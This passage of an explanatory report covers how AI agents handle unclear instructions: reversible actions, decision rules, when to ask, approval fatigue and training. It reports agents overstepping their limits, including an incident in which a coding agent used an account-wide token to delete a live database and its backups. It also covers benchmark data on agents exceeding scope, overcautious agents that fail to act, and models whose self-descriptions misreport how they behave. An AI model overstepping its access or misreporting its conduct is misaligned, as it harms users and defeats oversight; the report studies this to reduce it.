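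OpenAI gave better advice about uncertain instructions that a model finds in files or other tool outputs. If the model goes ahead on a guess, it should "loudly call out the assumption" in its final answer. For the exports, the agent's report could begin: "I kept the January and July 2024 exports (20 GB). Reply 'delete' to remove them." The manager can then see which exports the agent kept and how to change the result, which wouldn't be clear from "I made some assumptions about retention."

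## Acting conservatively when a mistake cannot be undone

The message about the 2024 exports works because the manager can still delete them after reading it. If the agent had permanently deleted them instead, the manager could only have pointed out the mistake. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) similarly says that a person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's mistake changes something outside the conversation. An early mistake can also prevent later corrections. For example, if the agent deletes the exports and then learns that the deletion log must give the number of records in each file, it can no longer count them.

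Reversibility is a matter of degree. Classical planning research calls an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the original state. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harm by agents that use tools, describes how later researchers replaced this yes-or-no test with finer distinctions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating would take too much effort. For example, staff could rebuild a recent export in 40 minutes, but they may never be able to recreate one from 2021 exactly, because the database has since changed.

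### Ways to limit the damage

If the agent can't settle a doubt before an action like this, it has several conservative options, each with a weakness.

| Option | With the exports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible substitute | Archive the folders instead of deleting them | The company may not be allowed to keep the data |
| Narrower scope | Delete folders by their exact names, not everything with "old" in its name | The list of names may still include a wrong one |
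| Preview | Show the manager what a deletion would remove | The drive may change before the agent acts, or nobody may look |
| Partial completion | Delete the six folders that aren't in doubt | Some tasks are worse half done, such as moving a database |
| Waiting | Do nothing until the manager replies | The audit is on Friday |

A preview can also show how to recover if the action turns out to be wrong. The system in *POLAR* works out a sequence of recovery steps and shows it to the person before they approve the action. If the agent can't find one, it should tell the person that too.

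An incident from April 2026 shows why an agent shouldn't assume it can reverse a deletion. PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses, kept its database with the hosting company Railway. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and its backups. It had been working on a task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes.

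Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's computer that covered the whole account, and used it to send a delete command. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used deleted the data at once. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. By 1 May, Railway (2026) had added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

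The same deletion could therefore be undone when made by one route but not by the other. An agent should check what its particular command does rather than assume it works the way deletion usually does on that system. The provider's fix is more dependable because it also protects users from an agent that never recognizes it is uncertain, but somebody still has to notice the deletion within 48 hours.

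### How agents behave when the damage could spread

Ji and colleagues designed their maintenance benchmark, UnderSpecBench, to test whether agents take this kind of care. It contains 69 routine operations tasks, each modelled on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. They wrote 32 versions of each request, combining four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about the target and two levels of potential damage, for a total of 2,208 prompts. Only the wording changed, so the correct action for a task was always the same. After each run, a program compared the system before and after to check whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or done more than the task required.

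The overall error rate of 55.8–67.8% excludes runs in which the agent took no action, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all runs. The rate across all runs is 27.0–46.3%.

How the agents compare depends on whether we count all runs or only those in which they acted. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode both overstepped in about 56% of the runs in which they acted. But DeepSeek acted in 83% of its runs and Haiku in only 48%, so DeepSeek overstepped in 46% of all runs and Haiku in 27%. Because Haiku acted less often, it did less damage but also completed fewer tasks correctly (21%, compared with 37%).

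Unclear targets caused most of the wrong-target errors. Among runs in which agents acted, the share that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% when the request named the exact object to 75.1% when it was vaguest about the target. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, raising the share from 31.9% to 50.4%. Signs that a mistake would spread made almost no difference to the share (37.3% and 37.6%) and barely reduced how often agents acted.

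Agents also did worst where mistakes spread most easily. They exceeded the scope of the task in 59.8% of runs that involved deploying software or directing traffic, and in 77.2% of runs that involved infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. No other type of task had a rate above 37.6%. Ji and colleagues explain that the two types with the highest rates rely on shared mechanisms. For example, an agent asked to silence one alert may change a rule that controls many.

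These figures come from models that are no longer the strongest, and the benchmark accepts only one action per task as correct, so it probably penalises a few defensible choices. The finding about damage is also limited to two levels that differed only in wording. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports that some agents respond to whether they can undo an action. In one test condition, four of 13 agents acted more often when the action was reversible, by 21 to 44 percentage points. This is reassuring only if agents also tell the user, and in another condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

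### What counts as the safest action

It isn't always obvious which action is the most cautious. Suppose it is Thursday evening, the manager can't be reached, and the agent has to do something about the two folders from 2024. The manager either wants them gone or wants to keep them. Write *u*(*a*, *i*) for the value of action *a* if the manager has intention *i*. Decision theorists and AI researchers have proposed several rules for such cases:

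- **Best worst case.** Choose the action with the highest minimum of *u*(*a*, *i*) over all plausible intentions. This is also called *maximin*.
- **Smallest maximum regret.** The regret of an action under an intention is how much worse it does than the best action for that intention, or max *u*(*b*, *i*) − *u*(*a*, *i*), where the maximum covers every available action *b*. Choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. This is also called *minimax regret*.
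- **No unapproved side effects.** Choose the best action among those that change only what the principal has said the agent may change.

The table gives made-up values in minutes of staff time saved. Archiving takes the folders off the drive, but someone has to empty the archive later, or fetch the folders back if the manager wanted them. Compressing frees some space and is easy to reverse. If the folders were supposed to be gone, leaving them alone means the manager has to explain them to the auditors.

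| Action | Manager wants them gone | Manager wants them kept | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 30 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Archive | 20 | −8 | −8 | 10 |
| Compress | 5 | −2 | −2 | 25 |
| Leave alone | −10 | 0 | −10 | 40 |

Each of the four actions is best under a different rule. Compressing has the best worst case, because it can lose at most 2 minutes. Archiving has the smallest maximum regret, because it is never more than 10 minutes worse than the best choice, while compressing is 25 minutes worse if the manager wanted the folders gone. If the manager hasn't approved any change to these two folders, an agent that avoids unapproved side effects has to leave them alone. An agent that maximises the average result should delete them if it is more than about 84% sure that the manager wants them gone.

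An agent that looks only at the worst case ignores what it could gain in other cases. Here it gives up 15 minutes in one case to save 6 in the other. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) found, in experiments where a program gradually learned what a user valued, that plans that minimised maximum regret came much closer to the best plan for the user's true preferences than maximin plans did. The experiments measured regret, which favoured the rule designed to reduce it, but closeness to what the user really wanted is a sensible measure.

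Regret is harder to control over a series of actions. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (2017) shows that an agent has to plan the whole series to minimise its maximum regret, because choosing the action with the smallest maximum regret at each step does not in general achieve this.

### Asking which side effects are acceptable

An agent that follows the rule about side effects doesn't need to imagine every intention the manager might have. The rule also helps it stay within unstated limits, which agents in AM-Bench nearly always broke. But an agent that never changes anything without approval may be unable to do its job, so it needs a good way to ask for approval.

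Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe a robot that has to cross an office and turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. On other routes the robot has to open a door, and on some it also has to move boxes that might contain something fragile. The robot sorts the features of the office into those it may change (its own position), those it must not change, and those it is unsure whether it may change (the carpet, doors and boxes). It leaves the features in the last group unchanged unless the user says it may change them.

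The researchers reject having the robot ask about every unknown feature, because that would be too tedious for the user. The robot first works out which features are relevant. A feature is relevant if the robot's best plan would change it under some possible set of permissions. One of the boxes and one of the doors are irrelevant because no best plan would change them.

The robot can then ask a single question, covering at most *k* features. It chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, where maximum regret is the largest amount by which another question could have turned out better. Suppose the agent may ask about only one thing, and leaving the 2024 folders alone is worth nothing. Deleting them would be worth 25 minutes if the manager allows it, and archiving them would be worth 20. If the agent asks about archiving, the worst case is that the manager forbids it but would have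 allowed deletion, so the agent misses out on 25 minutes. If it asks about deletion, it can miss out on at most 20, so that is the question it should ask.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the question with the smallest maximum regret, and that the robot never changes a feature without permission. They assume that the robot knows exactly how its actions affect the environment and how much each plan is worth. They also assume that its initial lists of permitted and forbidden features agree with the user's, and that the user's answer about one feature gives no information about the others. Finally, the robot must start with a safe plan for the method to improve on. Zhang, Durfee and Singh drop this last requirement in a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. There the robot tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before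 it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

The two guarantees don't depend on each other. If a designer uses a faster but less accurate method to choose the question, the robot may ask a less useful one, but it still won't act without permission. This makes the approach practical for a language model that chooses its questions imperfectly, as long as other software blocks unapproved changes. The assumption that the agent knows the effects of its actions is more of a problem. An agent that doesn't know that a nightly job reads the 2024 folders can't ask permission to break that job.

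One extension also shows when a question is unnecessary. If the robot may open a door as long as it closes it again, it has little reason to ask whether it can leave the door open, because closing it takes only one step, and more reason to ask about the carpet.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) consider an agent that doesn't know how its environment works and whose designers can't list everything that might go wrong. The agent has a large set of *world-models* that each predict the results of its actions, and it updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst case among those models.

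A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so it has a mentor who can choose actions for it. The agent estimates how well the mentor would do by drawing one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its pessimistic estimate of how well it would do itself by more than a random margin. It also defers if every plan has a worst case of zero reward.

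Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models and that the mentor's true behaviour is among its models of the mentor. They also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that those the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum. Under these assumptions, with probability one, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of deferring falls towards zero. Both results hold only in the limit, so they give no bound on how long this takes.

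The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, imagine a world-model that matches reality until the event happens and then gives no reward ever again. Let *w* be the probability that the agent assigned to this model at the start. Then the chance that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/*w*

If *w* is one in a thousand, the agent needs β = 99.999% for a 99% guarantee. The guarantee works because an agent that is pessimistic enough keeps the bleak model among those it considers, and therefore regards causing the event as worthless. Designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, but the agent's set of models must include one that detects it.

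The guarantee doesn't cover actions that the mentor chooses, and it no longer applies once the event has happened. If a manager once deleted files that were under a legal hold, the agent has a precedent for doing so. The theorem covers harmless and useful events as well as disasters, so the agent needs a mentor to do anything for the first time. Nobody can run the agent as described except with very simple sets of models, and Cohen and Hutter offer it as a guide for designing practical approximations.

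### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Most theories of learning assume that an agent can make up for any mistake by doing better later. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops this assumption. It defines catastrophe as any irreparable harm. At each step the agent has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall chance is the product of these, so small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

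The agent can ask a mentor what to do, but it should need to ask less and less often. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Under this assumption, which they call *local generalization*, using the mentor's action for situation *x*′ in situation *x* lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′, for some constant *L*.

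Even with this assumption, they prove that the general problem has no safe solution if the agent's questions become rare over time. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. This is because there can be so many different kinds of situation that the agent never asks about most of them and has to guess.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough, meaning the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations are also sufficiently spread out. The agent mostly follows what it has learned. It asks at random from time to time, and also whenever its situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. As the number of steps *T* grows, the expected gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe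 and the agent's goes to zero, and so does the share of steps at which the agent asks.

This can take a very long time. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on the gap shrinks like *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks like *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2). After a million steps, these come to 1% and 10% if one number describes each situation, and 52% and 72% if ten do. An agent might do better than these bounds, but they guarantee little for situations as complicated as a company's file system.

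An agent with work to do must do more than avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Trying an action could be disastrous, but so could avoiding it. Given a mentor, local generalization and standard learning-theory assumptions, they prove that an agent can do nearly as well as the mentor in environments with infinitely many states and no second chances. The average reward it loses per step compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help.

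All these results depend on how reliable the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can be an almost always safe mentor for some application, it may be better not to use AI for it. Local generalization is also a strong assumption in an office. A folder under a legal hold may look exactly like an ordinary one, so an agent that has watched the manager delete the ordinary folder would see no reason to ask about the other. The agent's measure of similarity has to include the facts that make an action dangerous, which is another reason to look those facts up first.

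### The case against caution

Doing nothing can also have irreversible consequences, so waiting for an answer is conservative only if the situation will be much the same when the answer arrives. If the law requires the company to erase the exports by Friday, leaving them in place past that deadline breaks the law. If an agent delays cancelling a stolen password, the thief has more time to use it.

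Worst-case reasoning also depends on which possibilities the agent considers. In the earlier table, compressing the folders had the best worst case. Suppose the agent also considers a remote possibility that a nightly job reads the folders and would fail, wasting 300 minutes, if anyone moved, compressed or deleted them. Leaving them alone becomes the best choice. Then suppose it also considers that the drive might fill up overnight and stop the company from taking orders, wasting 500 minutes, unless the agent frees some space. Leaving them alone becomes the worst choice. The agent's recommendation has changed twice without the agent considering how likely either possibility was. Minimising regret doesn't solve this, because adding remote possibilities can also change which choice has the smallest maximum regret.

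Cohen and Hutter limit the problem by ignoring the least probable models, but someone still has to choose β. If it is too low, the agent ignores real dangers, and if it is too high, almost every action looks terrible. They cite Gaskett (2003), who found in experiments that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

An agent that constantly defers to the user takes up so much of their time that it becomes useless. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes a prompt that lets an agent edit files and run tests freely but requires it to check with the user before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to others. The stated reason is that a pause takes little time, while an unwanted action can do a lot of harm. A single pause is short, but the list of actions to confirm includes deleting files, sharing code and posting comments, which a busy agent may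 do dozens of times a day. If an agent takes 200 actions and the user spends 10 seconds confirming each, the confirmations take about 33 minutes. Confirming only five irreversible actions takes 50 seconds, and the user is more likely to read each request.

UnderSpecBench gives some idea of what agents lose by holding back. Even when the request named the exact target, the two agents that used Claude Haiku 4.5 took no action in about 35% of runs. Stopping was sometimes right, because some of those requests were unclear about the action, but Ji and colleagues gave no credit for it. If a test penalised only harmful actions, though, an agent could pass by never doing anything. Paired tests avoid both problems by including a matching case in which the agent should go ahead.

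The people who run the systems can also reduce the caution an agent needs, as Railway did by adding its 48-hour delay. For actions that nobody can make reversible, such as sending an email to every customer, strictly requiring approval is still worth the wait.

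## When during a task to ask

The best time for an agent to ask the manager a question is usually after it has looked at whatever is quick to check and before it takes a step that depends on the answer. If it asks what "old" means before opening the shared drive, and every folder turns out to be from 2019, it has wasted the manager's time. But if it waits until it has deleted ten folders, the answer comes too late to save them.

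### How an answer loses its value

Gulati and colleagues express the loss from waiting as a bound. Write VoI(0) for the value of an answer at the start of the task, VoI(*t*) for its value at a later time *t*, and *C*(*t*) for the share of the work that the agent has by then committed to a guess. Then

VoI(*t*) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

Suppose an agent would save 10 minutes by learning at the start what "old" means. Once it has done 40% of the work based on a guess, the answer can save at most 6 minutes. Once that share passes 80%, a 2-minute question is no longer worth asking. The savings may shrink faster, because reconciling earlier work with new information also takes effort.

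How quickly an agent becomes committed to its assumptions probably depends on what information is missing. A missing goal affects almost every step from the beginning. A missing data source affects only the steps that use the data, and the agent may find the source while exploring. A missing constraint may go unnoticed until the agent has broken it.

The bound works better as a rule of thumb than as a theorem. Gulati and colleagues define *C*(*t*) as the fraction of actions so far that depend on the missing information. Read literally, this would reach 100% after a single such action, so it makes more sense as a share of the whole task. They also assume that nobody can undo committed work, which is true of a sent email but not of most code. And the bound covers only the harm of waiting, not the benefit, which is that the agent may find the answer itself or learn enough to ask a better question.

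### Supplying the answer early or late

Gulati and colleagues measured the effect of timing alone by not letting the agents choose when to ask. They used 84 task variants from LHAW, each with some information missing, and disabled the tool for asking questions. In five conditions, a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" supplied the missing information 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through the task, based on how many actions the same model took with full instructions. In a sixth condition, the agent had full instructions from the start, and in a seventh, it never got the missing information. They ran each condition three times with three or four models, for over 6,000 runs in total.

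The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (tool use in short runs of 6 to 20 actions), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repairs). Each case is one task variant run three times with one model, and the table shows the share of cases in which at least one run succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing information | Full instructions | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
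|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

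On MCP-Atlas, models that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as models that knew it from the start, but models that learned it at 70% did no better than those that never learned it. In one task, the user wanted a CSV file and the models assumed JSON. When they were told halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When they were told at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

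These runs are so short that the 10% point falls at the first action, or at the second in the longest, so the result is a good reason to settle the goal before starting. It doesn't show that an agent on a 200-step task can safely take the first 20 steps on a guess.

Input information lost its value more slowly. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables and often find the right one. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information stays useful until about halfway through a task, but on MCP-Atlas it raised success by only 0.03 when provided at the 30% and 50% points. The results on SWE-Bench Pro are better evidence of a slow decline.

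Clarification after the midpoint can still help, although they also claim in their abstract that it always leaves an agent worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, constraint information supplied 90% of the way through gave a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 without it, and late goal and input information helped too. The largest drop below the baseline in the table, for input information on MCP-Atlas at 90%, is about two cases out of 28. Elsewhere, they give a fairer summary, writing that the benefit fades without a sharp cutoff.

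The late gains also fit the bound poorly. On SWE-Bench Pro, providing goal information 90% of the way through the task closed about two-thirds of the gap between no information and full instructions. If the goal shaped nearly every step and those steps were irreversible, only about a tenth of the value should have remained. Agents can often revise code quickly, which probably explains much of the difference. Some of the repairs also took a fully informed agent only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same point.

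A late answer can waste work even when it leads to the right result. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would have skipped rose from 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% when it came at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, the share rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, since some of the extra actions were useful exploration.

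### When models ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which models could ask whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to ask for it, so these questions weren't entirely spontaneous.

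The researchers conclude that the models asked about goals too late. However, agents rarely succeeded on TheAgentCompany even with full instructions, and goal information didn't clearly help there at any point in a task. The conclusion therefore depends on timing results from other tasks.

Newer models have superseded all three. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models on requests that required something only the user knew, such as a new time for a family dinner. The prompt again told the models to ask for information they couldn't find. GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96.2% of attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%. Across all twelve models, the model never consulted the user in 29.5% of attempts. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of attempts in which the user replied.

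These figures measure whether agents asked, not when. But in one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls looking for something that only the user could supply. In a simpler harness, the same model asked the user and got the answer. Looking before asking is a good habit only if the agent stops once it has checked the likely places.

Agents seem to ask much less when the gap is less clear-cut. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated people put web tasks in their own words. Nine models asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, though a fifth of the runs used the original instructions. Only 24% of the questions were about a requirement the person had left out.

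Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question before every task lowered its average completion score on the reworded requests from 0.434 to 0.421. On tasks that involved taking an action, where the agent already had the complete original instruction, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. That drop is partly due to the scoring, because the simulated person replied with new constraints but the agent was still scored against the original instruction. Even so, the drop suggests that always asking first is a poor substitute for noticing what information is missing.

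Developers can't rely on a model's own description of when it asks questions, either. In *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 14 models answered a questionnaire about their typical behaviour. In 91.4% of responses, they chose the option of asking questions both before and after their first substantial answer, but they did so in only 15.9% of the everyday tasks.

### Interrupting people

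A question also interrupts whatever the manager is doing. *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004) found that the moment at which people were interrupted during computer tasks affected their emotional state and how considerate they found the interruption. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that people finished interrupted tasks faster than uninterrupted ones, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration and time pressure. An agent that measures only the minutes a question takes would miss these effects.

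Waiting until the person has finished isn't always kinder. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of household robots that learn about people's belongings, compared asking questions during a task with asking them afterwards. Some participants accepted the interruptions because they didn't want to remember details for later, while others valued working uninterrupted. If the manager has just been looking through the 2024 folders, a question about them may be easier to answer now than on Friday.

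Putting several questions in one message interrupts the manager less often. Suppose the manager needs 5 minutes to get back to work after each message and 1 minute to answer each question. Three separate questions take 18 minutes, while one message with all three takes 8. But if the agent holds the first question until two more come up, it may build on a guess in the meantime. The agent does better if it looks over the whole task before starting, lists the questions whose answers could change the work, and sends them together.

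For the exports, the agent could ask in one message what "old" means, whether the auditors want a deletion record, and whether to keep the two folders from 2024. It should leave out any question that the answer to another question is likely to settle. For example, if "old" probably means from before 2024, the agent can wait until the user confirms that before asking about the two folders.

### Working while waiting

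The agent doesn't have to stop while the manager is in a meeting. It can delete the folders that are clearly old and leave the doubtful ones alone, but the software has to allow this. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot with one tool that asks the user a question and waits for the reply, and another that tells the user something without waiting. In *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across several devices, independent operations can continue while a question is pending, but an action that requires consent must wait.

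Having other work can also be a reason to ask sooner. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can search the records for the information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also ask a person, keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the person replies.

In one of their examples, each period of delay costs 1 unit, notifying the person costs 1, the person's answer costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. The records have a 50% chance of containing the information, and if they do, one search finds it. The person is available half the time. If the agent has no other work, searching first costs 3.1 units on average and asking first costs 3.3. If it has one period of other work, searching first costs 3.6 and asking first costs 3.55.

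The order changes because an agent with other work can do it while the person answers, but not while it searches. The new order is only slightly better here, and the person has to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%. An agent that asks more often isn't necessarily worse at managing someone's time. The model assumes that answers are always correct and that the agent knows all these probabilities, which a real agent would have to estimate.

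Choosing the order of questions is harder when several agents share one manager. In an example from Wang and colleagues, agent A has an urgent task but can probably find its answer in the records, while agent B has a less urgent task and probably can't. The manager should answer A first. If agent C joins with a question only the manager can answer, the manager should instead answer B first while A searches. A will probably find its own answer, which leaves the manager free for C.

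An agent therefore can't work out its place in the queue from its own task alone. In simulations with three or four tasks, a method that accounts for how each pair of tasks delays the other reduced costs by 18–31% on average compared with three common rules.

### Approval fatigue

An agent usually asks for permission at the last moment, after it has chosen an action, and people nearly always say yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 93% approval rate for Claude Code and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop closely checking what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%, though most of the commands were probably harmless.

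A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. People who approve prompts quickly may also see more of them, which would explain part of the decline.

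Suppose one command in 1,000 would waste 10 hours. Someone who catches every one of these commands saves an average of 36 seconds per prompt. Someone who catches 17% of them saves about 6 seconds, and someone who catches 5% saves less than 2. If each prompt takes 4 seconds to read, the prompts are worthwhile early in the session, when the person catches 17%, but not later, when they catch 5%.

Removing approvals without replacing them would be risky, because agents often overstepped when Ji and colleagues switched approvals off. Anthropic now uses an automated check to review most actions instead. In the same experiment, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. The user takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

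The check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overstepping, it missed 17%. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

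People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Attention may not explain the whole difference, because a plan probably contains more to disagree with. A plan also comes before most of the work, so changing it then wastes little work. For the exports, the agent will probably get a more careful answer if it sends one list of the folders it intends to delete than if it asks for permission before each deletion.

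## Training agents to ask, assume or hold back

A developer can prompt an agent to send one plan instead of dozens of permission requests, but how readily the agent asks also depends on its training. The usual training methods do little to encourage it to ask questions.

### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Most chat models go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare replies to the same message, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) points out that the raters don't see how the conversation would continue, so a full answer based on a wrong guess can look better than a question that would have led to the right answer one message later. *CollabLLM*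 (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism.

Some stronger chat models do ask very little. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) tested models on IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions. GPT-4.1 asked about 18% of the vague ones and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 12%, while Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, asked about 65%. None asked about the clear ones. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. Judging by the percentages, the test appears to have had only 17 vague instructions, and the models differ in many ways besides how people rated their replies.

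In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies to choose between clarifying questions. Training on its choices raised Llama 2's score for correct answers from 25.9 to 28.3 out of 100, but lowered Llama 3's from 31.5 to 30.9. Training on questions chosen by the answers they eventually led to raised the scores to 32.8 and 36.5. Ratings of single replies are therefore a poor guide to which question is useful, although the test doesn't show how much such ratings discourage questions in general.

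Developers also train agents on tasks where a program checks the result, and what the agents learn depends on whether they can get answers to their questions. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point and the agent's best guess is right 80% of the time. If nobody answers questions, guessing earns 0.8 points on average and stopping to ask earns nothing, so the agent learns to guess, even about which folder to delete. If a simulated user always answers correctly and there is no penalty for asking, asking earns the full point, so the agent learns to ask even when it is 99% sure. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) describes current agents as largely optimised for working alone, so too much guessing is probably the more common problem.

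Training an agent with simulated users who answer its questions isn't enough to teach it when to ask. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks with simulated users, using only task results as the training signal. Its trip-planning score rose from 26.7% to 42.3%, but its accuracy at judging whether an IN3 instruction needed a question barely changed, from 65.7% to 66.1%.

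### Prompts and separate agents

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change its prompt. A single confidence score doesn't show whether an agent is unsure because the shop sells forty similar shirts or because the user never mentioned a colour. Only the second calls for a question. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues similarly separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about what the model predicts when it makes tool calls.

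Matsnev has the model rate how incomplete the request is before it chooses an action. A rating of 0 means the request contains every relevant detail, 0.5 means at least one detail is open, and 1 means critical details are missing. The model then proposes an action and separately states its confidence in it. If the first rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent has to ask.

Matsnev tested this prompt with five models on shopping and household tasks, and removed details from half of the tasks. For example, a household request might become "put a mug somewhere". The measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests it asked about. On the household tasks, the prompt averaged 0.68, 73% higher than a prompt with a single confidence score.

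That improvement is less impressive than it sounds. When half the requests are incomplete, an agent that always asks gets an F1 of 0.67 and is right half the time. The household agents did better than that at telling complete requests from incomplete ones, getting about 68% right. On the shopping tasks, however, the average F1 was 0.46 and the agents were right about 49% of the time. GPT-5.1 asked about only one in ten of the incomplete shopping requests.

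The extra instructions also interfered with the agents' tasks. Across all the benchmarks, agents completed 27.0% of tasks with the new prompt and 28.6% with the single score. Matsnev found runs in which the agent wrote at length about whether the request was complete, then gave little thought to what to do.

*Ask or Assume?* uses one agent to look for missing information and another to write the code. On SWE-bench Verified coding problems with information removed, this system solved 69.4% using Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked few questions on simple problems and more on complex ones.

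Detecting a gap still depends on the model's judgment, and *CONTRA* (2026) reports that both *Ask or Assume?* and ordinary prompting often miss necessary questions. CONTRA first collects a wide range of possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change the program. Starting with a wide search makes sense because an agent can't evaluate a question it hasn't thought of. With a limit of five questions, CONTRA had the highest F1 of the methods compared for all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

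### Judging a reply by what happens next

If raters undervalue questions because they can't see the rest of the conversation, one remedy is to simulate it. Zhang and colleagues do this in six steps:

1. They take a question to which people have given several correct answers, and treat each answer as what one user wants.
2. The model drafts six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
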